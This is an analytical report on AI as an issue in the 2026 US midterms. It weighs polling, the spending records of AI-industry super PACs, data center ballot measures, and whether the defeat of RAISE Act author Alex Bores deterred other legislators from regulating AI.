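A survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries produced a much higher figure, with just over a third putting AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). But a concern about the next five years may not decide how someone votes this year. Public First, the British firm that ran the survey, also polls for Politico but has no connection with the network that supported Bores.

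### From September to the general election

Estimates of the share of voters for whom AI mattered in the autumn range from 1 percent to more than half, mostly because pollsters asked people to do different things. The AP-NORC and Gallup figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the exit poll figure from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and the Republican firm Cygnal's figure from Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

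| Survey | Sample | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Named the most important issues in their vote, with several allowed | AI: 35% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Registered voters | Rated how important data center construction was to their vote | "Extremely important": 30% |
| Exit polls, November 3 | Voters | Rated data centers as a factor in their vote | A major factor: over half |
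| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | Said what drove their vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of any option |

Respondents in the AP-NORC survey could name several issues as major factors in their vote, and 35 percent named AI. By comparison, 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran. Most of those who named AI also named several other issues, so one of those might well have been the main reason for their vote.

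PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the largest survey of the election, found that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. The poll sampled about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News.

How people voted is a better test of whether an issue matters to them than how they rated it. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. It also concluded that opposition to data centers had helped Democrats, since most opponents voted Democratic. In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) likewise found that opponents of local data centers had voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But Democrats were already more likely to dislike data centers, so many of these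 opponents would have voted the same way anyway.

A poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Voters can trust one party more on an issue without basing their vote on it, and Climate Power had an interest in showing that the issue helped Democrats.

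It is hard to measure how much AI's importance to voters rose after June, because none of these pollsters published results for the same question in both June and November. Cygnal's 1 percent is lower than The Argument's 6 percent in June, but people could name two issues in the June poll, so the figures don't show that AI's importance fell. By November, AI was clearly not a leading reason for most people's votes. Data centers had more influence, though perhaps only as one complaint among several.

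### Data centers, jobs and catastrophic risk

Voters are strongly hostile to data centers, which a legislator might take as support for AI safety laws. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that support for building them nationally fell from 65 percent of voters in March 2025 to about 36 percent in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14 to 53 percent. In Pennsylvania, 83 percent of likely voters under 30 opposed their development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On November 3, opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

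But people's views of data centers have little to do with dangerous AI models. Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute found that the expected effect on a community's quality of life was nearly three times as important to those views as any other factor they measured, including electricity prices. Mills reported that Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." The RAISE Act would not stop anyone from building a data center. A Manhattan voter who cared most about data centers had more reason to choose Lasher, who wanted a moratorium on them, than to choose Bores.

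Worries about jobs are just as widespread, but addressing them would also require different laws. In the March survey by Blue Rose Research, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. Asked what it should do, 54 percent wanted it to ensure new jobs and 17 percent wanted it to give people money. Bores's "AI Dividend" was a version of the less popular answer. The firm also concluded that discussions of AI regulation and policy details were "missing the point" for voters, who wanted to know who was looking out for them. The firm was testing messages for Democrats, but its conclusion applies to the RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports.

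Quinnipiac asked about policies closer to the act. In its September 24–27 poll of 1,202 adults, 91 percent called AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, EconoTimes reported. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and even Leading the Future says it wants strong ones. The independent standards in the question were also stricter than New York's final law, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. Respondents who want AI to be safe may not have thought about who should check it or whether Congress should override state laws.

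In a survey conducted from the day before the primary to June 28, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, whether the country was ahead of China and how AI would affect inequality between countries. The first two questions relate more to Leading the Future's argument for lighter rules than to safety reporting.

Survey evidence on children's safety is more limited. It would also be a poor measure of support for the RAISE Act, because both networks promise to protect children online and the act is mainly about catastrophic risk.

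### Candidates who take AI money

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI predicted in June that candidates would eventually refuse AI money. No pollster appears to have published a survey on whether voters think less of a candidate who accepts or benefits from it. The nearest evidence is Pew's autumn survey of 3,917 registered voters. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, while 8 percent liked them. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44 percent and 14 percent. However, that question was about an official's policy, and officials who support local data centers don't necessarily take AI companies' money, or vice versa.

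Politico's polling found that only 9 percent of respondents recognized the donor group Leading the Future. That makes it less likely that voters punished candidates because of the group's name, but ads can identify the donors, as several ads supporting Bores did.

### From national surveys to one district

National surveys are a weak guide to the Manhattan primary. The 12th is one of 435 House districts of roughly equal population, so a national sample of 3,008 would include about seven of its residents, not all of them Democrats. Its residents also have unusually high incomes, and many work in technology. AI may have mattered more to voters there than elsewhere, particularly after months of advertising about Bores.

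Even The Argument's 6 percent would have been enough to matter in such a close race. If 6 percent of the district's voters had chosen on AI alone and five out of six of them had picked Bores, he would have gained a net four points, about the margin by which he lost. But because Lasher had a similar record, such voters had less reason to favor Bores than if he had faced an opponent of regulation. A legislator who does face one might gain more from the issue than Bores did, provided voters know the two candidates disagree.

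## How AI-funded candidates fared in other 2026 races

Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat in 2026. In all other races it supported candidates, as Public First mostly did, so no other race repeated the conditions in Manhattan. But the two networks and their allies spent on dozens of other congressional candidates, and those results give some idea of the effect of AI money when rival groups are not spending for and against the same candidate.

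### The spring primaries

Texas and North Carolina voted first, in early March. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission, the arm of Leading the Future that backs Republicans, helped three candidates win nominations in crowded Texas primaries. It spent the most on Chris Gober, about $747,000 by late February, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf. It also spent about $511,000 on ads for Jessica Steinmann in the 8th district. If AI money decided any primary in 2026, it could plausibly have been Gober's, since nearly doubling a candidate's advertising could easily matter in a crowded field.

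Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Public First had a more mixed night. The group had spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in her North Carolina Democratic primary, where she finished just over 1,000 votes ahead, with a recount to come. Transformer later listed her as the winner.

Foushee would have lost the nomination if about 500 of her voters had switched to her opponent. If Public First's ads won over that many people, they saved her seat at roughly $3,200 a vote. But she was an incumbent, and a 1,000-vote win after $1.6 million in outside help does little to show that the network's support is effective. As in Manhattan, the race was close enough that the money may have decided it, but the result doesn't show that it did.

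In Texas, three of Public First's candidates and one of American Mission's went to runoffs in late May, and all four won. The table uses figures from an unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Runoff winner | Supported by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Mealer (R), 9th district | Public First | $708,000 | 69–31 |
| Tom Sell (R), 19th district | Leading the Future | $579,000 | 66–34 |
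| Carlos De La Cruz (R), 35th district | Public First | $1.49 million | 58–42 |
| Colin Allred (D), 33rd district | Public First | $400,000 | 55–45 |

Mealer's total includes $98,000 of ads against her opponent. She won by 38 points, a margin too large for the ads to plausibly explain. Allred's victory is more interesting because he beat a sitting congresswoman, Julie Johnson. But he was a former congressman, and Public First spent less on him than on either of the others.

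Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's mid-March primaries. Crypto had most of the losses. Molly White's post-election review, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), reports that crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford in the 7th House district, and that both candidates won.

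Leading the Future spent heavily to support two candidates in Illinois. Melissa Bean won in the 8th district, but Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman with a famous name who was trying to regain his old seat, lost in the 2nd. The network had spent $1.4 million on Jackson. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the spending tracker White runs alongside her newsletter, shows only Bores and one Senate candidate accounting for more of the network's spending.

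### Two nearly perfect records

The Illinois results did little damage to the overall record. In early April, Shaw (2026) wrote in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* that the industry's groups had still won nearly every race they had entered. By early July, CNBC counted 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jackson, had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and won all but Bores's.

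Public First had almost as good a record while arguing for stricter rules. Both groups could do so well only because they rarely opposed each other in the same race and many of their candidates were likely to win anyway. Their records are therefore weak evidence that AI spending nearly always succeeds or that Bores faced nearly unstoppable opposition.

White's figures for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, show how much difference the choice of races makes. After the November election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they had looked beforehand:

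| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |

These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake claimed. With 74 wins from favorites, Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still reported a win rate of 80 percent. It won about half of the competitive races. Roughly half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. The 92 percent figure doesn't reflect this, because a $50,000 contribution to a sure winner and a $64 million defeat each count as one race.

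White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. A super PAC spreads fairly small sums among candidates who will win anyway, partly to reward their loyalty and partly to improve its win record. A strong record makes the group look powerful to other legislators.

Even 10 wins out of 18 is hard to interpret, because nobody can directly observe how often those candidates would have won without the money. Winning half its races is a very good result for a group that backs underdogs but a bad one for a group that backs slight favorites.

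### How far the same problem affects the AI groups

Leading the Future backed many candidates in seats that were safe for their party. In April it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News described all three districts as reliably Republican, and President Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. Think Big, its Democratic arm, later spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, the incumbent in a safe Democratic seat in the Bronx.

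White's tracker, *Election results*, counts AI and crypto groups together and covers 88 seats. It shows that the groups achieved their aim in 80 of the primaries, or 91 percent, failed in four and had mixed results in four. They did much worse in dollar terms, with 28 percent of the $133.8 million they spent in those primaries going to the losing side, because the races they lost tended to be expensive ones.

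But a safe seat can have a close primary. New York's 12th district is very safe for Democrats, and Lasher beat Bores there by about four points. Fox News thought outside money might well decide the three Republican primaries, since each candidate faced challengers from his own party. The criticism therefore applies fully to money spent on an incumbent such as Torres, if he had no serious opponent, but much less to money spent on an open seat like Gober's. The Cook Political Report ratings that White's tracker uses for November measure the contest between the parties, so they don't show which primaries were close.

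For that reason the general election is a better place to look for the AI groups' equivalent of Fairshake's 18 competitive races.

### The competitive races on November 3

By the morning of November 4, news organizations had called twelve competitive general election races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). AI groups had spent money in nine of them. White counts a race as competitive if Cook rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side in late October. The table lists each group's position and whether the November result matched it. Some of the spending took place only in the primary.

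| Race | AI group's position | Amount | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
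| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | $977,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
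| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks. In its Kansas ad, the group promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit."

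AI groups got the result they wanted in four of the 11 cases. Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two of its three. About $7.6 million of the $10 million went to the losing side. These results are much worse than 25 wins out of 26, and they support White's view that these groups look far less formidable when the easy races are excluded.

These results show less about whether AI money, or a candidate's position on AI, changed any votes. Republicans lost eight of these nine races, regardless of which AI group had supported or opposed them. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts beat an independent. Public First has a better record largely because it was on the Democratic side in Colorado. The Republican it helped nominate in Alabama lost, even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their own favor.

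Democrats took both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran for the Republican losses, according to *Vice President Vance names Iran war as the 'real reason' GOP lost midterms* (Gunn, 2026). Vance had his own reasons for choosing that explanation, but a swing of that size would have defeated many Republicans with or without AI money.

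### Why so little AI money went into close races

Five days before the election, Sledge reported that AI groups had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million available, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

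The final share was probably somewhat higher, because spending continued until the vote. Stan put Leading the Future's total for the general election at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats. After the primaries, roughly $8.5 million in AI money may have gone into the contested races in the table. That total uses the latest figure for Graham and counts all of her support. It would be about 11 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the cycle, still a small share for groups that hoped to influence who would write the country's AI laws.

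Crypto groups took the opposite approach. They spent more than $64 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, in Ohio, but he won. Fairshake had publicly taken credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024 after a similar campaign. White calculated that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. The Ohio race accounts for about 86 percent of that, so reports that the two industries wasted a fortune in November are mainly about crypto.

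The Ohio result still has some bearing on Bores's defeat. Brown faced nearly eight times as much hostile or rival spending as Bores did, though in a much larger electorate. That money came from Fairshake, the group that Leading the Future had copied. Brown also ran in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Fairshake had seemed to show in 2024 that it could end his career, but he was back in the Senate two years later.

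### "Data Center Darline"

Outside Manhattan, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham through a primary runoff and the general election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called this the network's only competitive race on November 3. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in one of the night's biggest surprises.

Published figures for the network's spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. White reported the lowest figure the morning after the election and listed the highest in her tracker a month later, so late filings probably explain most of the gap.

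Andrews ran ads calling her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the ads presented Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data center than about her constituents' cost of living. It adds that being one of the largest recipients of AI money "didn't help" Graham. Part of that money came through Building the Future, a super PAC that Leading the Future's network set up late in the cycle to support candidates who favored data centers. The group was an odd source of help for Graham, since Andrews was already using data centers to attack her. It began advertising in mid-October.

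This is the strongest example from 2026 of a race where AI money may have hurt the candidate it was meant to help, and it fits Joshua Achiam's prediction in June that politicians would start refusing such money. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups had spent $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists only crypto money. Graham could have lost for the same reasons. To isolate the effect of AI money, someone would have to compare her result with those of similar Republicans who didn't have it. Even then, the attacks over data centers might have worked without any money from Leading the Future, because Trump's own support for data centers was so well known.

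### The two networks' accounts of the result

Leading the Future lost its biggest race of the autumn. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. But most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to the same article, and Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Public First had spent 28 percent of its money supporting Republicans. If a candidate's defeat means that voters rejected the backers' views on AI, then they rejected the views of both networks.

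Hashim, writing for Transformer, thought the groups that favor safety rules had "won big." In the races White listed, their wins were in Colorado and North Carolina, plus Nebraska, where Public First's help had ended with the primary. Rutinel's victory in Colorado deserves some weight because he had campaigned on AI regulation and unseated a Republican incumbent. Hashim also wrote that AI didn't seem to have decided most people's votes, but he still expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. That is reasonable, since legislators judge how much of a threat a group poses partly by its recent record.

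Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions before the election. It argued for its success mostly by citing its list of winners, which it had promoted since the spring. The morning after the vote, White predicted that the industry would tell "a very different story" from hers, and Fairshake soon did, citing its 92 percent figure. Leading the Future could likewise cite its 25 primary winners as of July and the safe incumbents it supported in the autumn.

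Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. OpenAI had been keeping its distance from Leading the Future for months, so his remark isn't an admission by the network. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given the network $25 million, and Altman had no obvious reason to belittle the results if he thought the money was buying useful influence.

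The easy wins may still help the industry, because most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in safe seats will be in Congress when it considers AI legislation and may remember who helped them. But a high win rate is poor evidence that a super PAC can defeat candidates it opposes. The group's record against opponents matters more to a legislator worried about being attacked, and in 2026 that record is one narrow win in Manhattan, which the group may not have caused.

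### The votes on data centers

On the same day, voters in 41 places decided on local measures about data centers, and in 40 they chose to restrict them. The average margin was 49 points, roughly three votes to one, according to an article by Barbara Trish listed in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* coverage. No candidate backed by either network won a contested race by a similar margin.

Some advocates took this as evidence of a broader demand to control AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the advocacy group Evitable, argued in a Fortune commentary that the midterms weren't really about data centers and that voters wanted a pause on AI itself. The idea has some appeal, because nobody could vote on November 3 to slow the training of more capable models, and a measure against a data center was perhaps the closest option on the ballot.

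The measures are weak evidence for it. Voters were deciding whether a particular kind of building should go up nearby, and the Harvard researchers found that people judge this mainly by its effect on local life. Someone could want strict rules for AI developers and still welcome the tax revenue from a data center.

The 41 places were also not a random sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because people have organized around the issue, often in response to a nearby project. Large majorities in those places do not show how voters elsewhere would decide, although national surveys have also found strong opposition.

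Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat scored close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but far apart on data centers, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Even if anger over data centers helped Democrats, the party's members held, on average, roughly the same views as Republicans on the subjects the RAISE Act covers.

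Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. Judging whether that position hurt them requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If most House Republicans were, then most of the losers would have been too, even if no voter had thought about AI.

Democratic campaigns and allied outside groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers, Newsweek reported, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent on the whole cycle. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told the magazine that the election was about "costs and corruption." He said voters saw data center builders getting tax breaks while their own bills went up. That message gives legislators a popular reason to oppose AI companies, but it leads more naturally to rules on electricity prices and subsidies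 than to incident-reporting rules for frontier models.

### Whether the Manhattan race caused the retreat

Sledge suggested that the story of AI in the midterms might turn out to be a single New York primary that "forced the industry to step away from the limelight." He also described rising public anger over data centers and jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." If the primary caused the industry's retreat, then the expensive effort to back Bores protected other legislators, but if public opinion caused it, they would have been safer by November whatever happened to him.

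The case for treating the Manhattan race as an exception is strongest on attack ads. In the week of the primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run a campaign like the one against Bores against anyone else, according to a news report republished by Encode. That prediction, made more than four months before the election, proved correct. White's tracker lists no spending by the network against any other candidate.

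The group attacked only one candidate before the June 23 primary and none afterwards, so it is hard to know whether it dropped a plan to attack more or had always intended to make an example of just one.

Leading the Future's caution in the general election needs a different explanation. In mid-July, weeks after Bores lost, Axios still expected that the largest AI spending might be yet to come. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported, using White's data, that AI groups had raised $107 million for federal races and spent $55.5 million by mid-August. Leading the Future had the money for a big autumn campaign but chose not to run one. It finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. Public hostility to AI had become more obvious by then, which would have given the group good reason to hold back if it expected its ads to backfire.

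Hostility can't be the whole explanation, because in October, at the height of the backlash, the group launched a super PAC for supporters of data centers. It was still willing to be linked to the least popular part of the industry if it thought a race was worth the effort.

Leading the Future may also have avoided close general elections for strategic reasons, though its leaders have not said so. It wanted allies in both parties to help pass a national AI law, and spending heavily for a Republican in a race that might decide control of the Senate would have angered the Democrats, who looked likely to win. A primary in a safe seat doesn't carry that risk, because the same party wins the seat either way. If this inference is right, the group was following the plan it announced in April, when it picked three candidates in reliably Republican districts, and it retreated less than the drop in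 spending suggests.

Even that plan was at risk in Montana's 1st district, where American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, one of the three. The morning after the election, White listed the supposedly reliable seat among the four races too close to call.

Public First also pulled back. In early July, Brad Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November. In late October, White's page for the network showed reported spending in 14, with 56 percent of the money supporting Bores. The network may have paid for other advertising that does not appear there, as it did through Latino Victory Fund in Colorado. But the most likely reason for the shortfall is that its super PACs spent much of their money on the Manhattan race and their donors did not quickly replace it. Public opinion is a poor explanation, since most voters say they want the kind of rules the group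 supports.

The expensive rematch that Carson had said he would welcome never took place. White lists no Leading the Future money in Rutinel's Colorado race, though he looked like the obvious next target as a Democrat running on AI regulation in a competitive district. Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent, apparently all in the last two weeks, since none of it was on her page in late October.

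State legislators also need to consider state races. Jenkins reported in August that AI groups on both sides were trying to influence some state elections, and Leading the Future had funded a super PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026). A governor who opposes AI rules can veto a bill, or insist on weakening it as Hochul did in New York, even if no super PAC attacks the legislator who wrote it.

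## What legislators did about AI after the primary

Before the primary, Bores warned that his defeat would scare other politicians away from regulating AI. In the five months since the primary, most of the legislators who have drawn attention on the subject have asked for stricter rules. Their conduct is the most direct evidence on the deterrent effect, in which legislators drop, soften or never introduce AI bills for fear of heavy spending against them. But the evidence is skewed toward legislators who act, because introducing a bill is much easier to notice than deciding not to.

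### What deterrence would look like

If the attacks on Bores deterred other legislators, they might introduce fewer AI bills, leave out the strictest clauses, or withdraw or stop pushing for bills they had already introduced. Legislative records seldom show the motives for these choices. Most bills fail in any year, and a sponsor who gives up can usually cite a shortage of votes or a hostile governor.

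It is harder to detect when a legislator has been deterred. One who considers an AI bill, thinks of Bores's defeat and decides to work on housing instead leaves no draft or vote behind. Few would admit to it, because they would look weak and other lobbies would learn that threats work on them. Legislators who defy the industry are more eager to say so, so public statements make legislators as a group look braver than they are.

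The calendar also limits what a comparison of legislators' conduct before and after the June 23 primary can show. Most state legislatures meet between January and early summer, so they had finished or nearly finished the year's work by then. Most members of Congress left Washington in mid-September to campaign. Legislators have therefore had few chances since the primary to introduce or abandon a bill. Leading the Future had also been attacking Bores since November 2025, while legislators elsewhere were preparing their bills for 2026. Any legislator the attacks frightened then would have gone quiet before the primary, and the comparison would miss them.

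No legislator appears to have said publicly that the attacks or the defeat led them to drop an AI bill. The table lists five legislators who had already written or sponsored one.

| Legislator | Role in AI legislation | Ads against them by Leading the Future | Since June 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D, New York) | Wrote the RAISE Act | $8.2 million | Founded a nonprofit on AI policy |
| Micah Lasher (D, New York) | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | None | Won a seat in Congress; no new AI proposal apparent |
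| Doug Fiefia (R, Utah) | Wrote a state transparency bill | None reported | Promised to keep working on AI in the state Senate |
| Scott Wiener (D, California) | Wrote SB 53 | None | Won a seat in Congress; wants limits on computing power |
| Lori Trahan (D, Massachusetts) | Co-wrote the federal FRONTIER Act | None | Making her bill stricter |

These five are a poor sample of legislators. All but Lasher had made AI one of their main issues, so they had more to lose by abandoning it than a legislator considering a first AI bill.

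### Lasher and Bores

Lasher won the general election on November 3, as expected in such a Democratic district. In June he had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, but he appears to have made no new proposal since. He can't introduce a bill in Congress until he takes office in January, so his silence doesn't show that he is afraid to act. But it fits the impression his campaign gave that he would rather vote for an AI bill than write one.

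Bores is no longer a candidate but has kept working on AI. In August he told Jenkins that people had regarded AI as "a minor or latent issue" and that his race had proved them wrong. He thought AI differed from cryptocurrency because it affects almost everyone and motivates donors as well as voters. Spending records support his claim about donors, but surveys offer less support for his claim about voters, few of whom put AI near the top of their concerns.

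Bores's nonprofit, Who Decides, follows the approach he used to get the RAISE Act through the legislature. He built a coalition of 55 organizations for the act, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools, according to Gioino. A standing coalition like that could help the next legislator who writes an AI bill, since Bores would have allies ready before any attack began.

Bores ran for Congress instead of another Assembly term, so he will presumably leave the Assembly at the end of December. Anyone who wants to strengthen the RAISE Act in 2027 will need a new lead sponsor there. The attacks did not cause that vacancy, because Bores would also have left if he had won.

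### Fiefia and Wiener

Doug Fiefia of Utah had already resisted pressure from the White House, which targeted his transparency bill early in its campaign against state AI laws. He won his state Senate primary on the day Bores lost. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios that week.

A Republican legislator in Utah probably has more to fear from a Republican White House than from a super PAC, so Fiefia's defiance is good evidence that some sponsors do not back down easily. He made his promise knowing that Bores had lost. But the Utah legislature does not begin its next regular session until January, and he has not yet shown that he will write another bill.

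Wiener's career is the closest match to Bores's. As a California state senator, he wrote SB 53, the law whose text Governor Hochul wanted to substitute for the original RAISE Act. He then ran for the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, the retiring former House speaker. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Pelosi endorsed his Democratic opponent and that Wiener won a tight race. Bores, who also wrote an AI law, had lost to the retiring member's choice in Manhattan.

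Wiener's success shows that someone can write a prominent AI safety law and still reach Congress. It is little evidence of how he would have fared against $8 million of attack ads, because Leading the Future never attacked him. It is unclear why the group left him alone. Wiener's SB 53 was mild enough for the group to accept a New York law modeled on it, but he had also written a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

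Wiener has since asked for much more than SB 53 contains. On December 3 he called for "very strong action" within the first 100 days of the new Congress. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, perhaps with ever less human involvement. He told Axios that the government should not allow it until strong guardrails exist, if ever. He also wanted a regulator and a cap on the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training. He made these demands a month before taking office, which suggests he did not see Bores's defeat as a reason to keep them modest.

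### Governors and state legislatures

The clearest changes at state level came from governors who had earlier resisted stricter rules. Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies and on "kill switches," which let developers shut their systems down. Colvin (2026) reported the order for the Associated Press in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had set out his state's plans in a speech the day before. In New York, Hochul now wants to build on the RAISE Act, which she had insisted on weakening, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*.

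Hochul endorsed Lasher and stood beside him on election night, so if the Manhattan race showed that AI laws are dangerous to their supporters, she was well placed to see it. However, governors, unlike most state legislators, already have national reputations and large campaign funds. Newsom and Shapiro are also both likely candidates for president, so they gain more from attention than a state assembly member does.

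Trahan wrote that state lawmakers in Massachusetts and across the country "are asking how far they can go, not whether to go at all." She also pointed to Illinois, which has the first state law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. New York's final law has no such requirement, so Illinois has gone further than Bores managed to. This is the best evidence that state legislators did not retreat to the weakest existing model. But Illinois legislators normally finish their spring session by the end of May, so they may have decided on the bill before the primary. If so, the law shows that the attacks on Bores had not stopped them, but it doesn't show how they reacted to his defeat.

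State legislators may worry more about the AI industry's other political spending than about Leading the Future's. Jenkins reported in August that AI interests, mostly Meta and Google, had put more than $20 million into state-level races. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas. Leading the Future had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, including Utah. The industry mostly supported friendly candidates, but this can also deter legislators from writing AI bills if they expect the money to help their opponents. The spending evidently did not keep California and Illinois from adopting two of the country's strictest AI laws.

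Even Representative Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had pledged $5 million to help elect governor of Florida, moved toward regulation. By August he had announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, which had failed to pass that year. Public First was also running ads for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds may have been following voters on data centers, which were politically easy to oppose in 2026, but he clearly did not think that accepting the industry's help obliged him not to regulate it.

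### Preemption and the bills in Congress

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted any federal AI bill to override state AI laws, which he told CNBC in July were "hurting innovation." Earlier attempts to override them had failed, according to Trahan. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, their main tax and spending package. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The White House then failed to get the same ban into a defense bill.

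Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing." But he added many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a minimum federal privacy standard.

A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, whereas the kind of preemption Scalise wanted would set a ceiling. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. New York could keep its shorter deadline if Congress adopted 15 days as a floor, but a 15-day ceiling would eliminate the concession that Bores and Gounardes were best known for winning. Lieu's remarks suggest that Democrats would accept some national standards, so future disputes will probably be over how strict those standards are and whether states may add to them. The 99–1 vote took place before Bores entered the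 race, so the race did not cause senators' resistance to a bare ban on state laws.

In the summer, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains safety and transparency requirements for developers of frontier models. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). This suggests that members were not generally afraid of the subject. But the count includes both bills to restrain AI companies and bills to support them, so it can't show whether bills to restrain them became rarer. Members also introduce many bills that they know will never get a vote.

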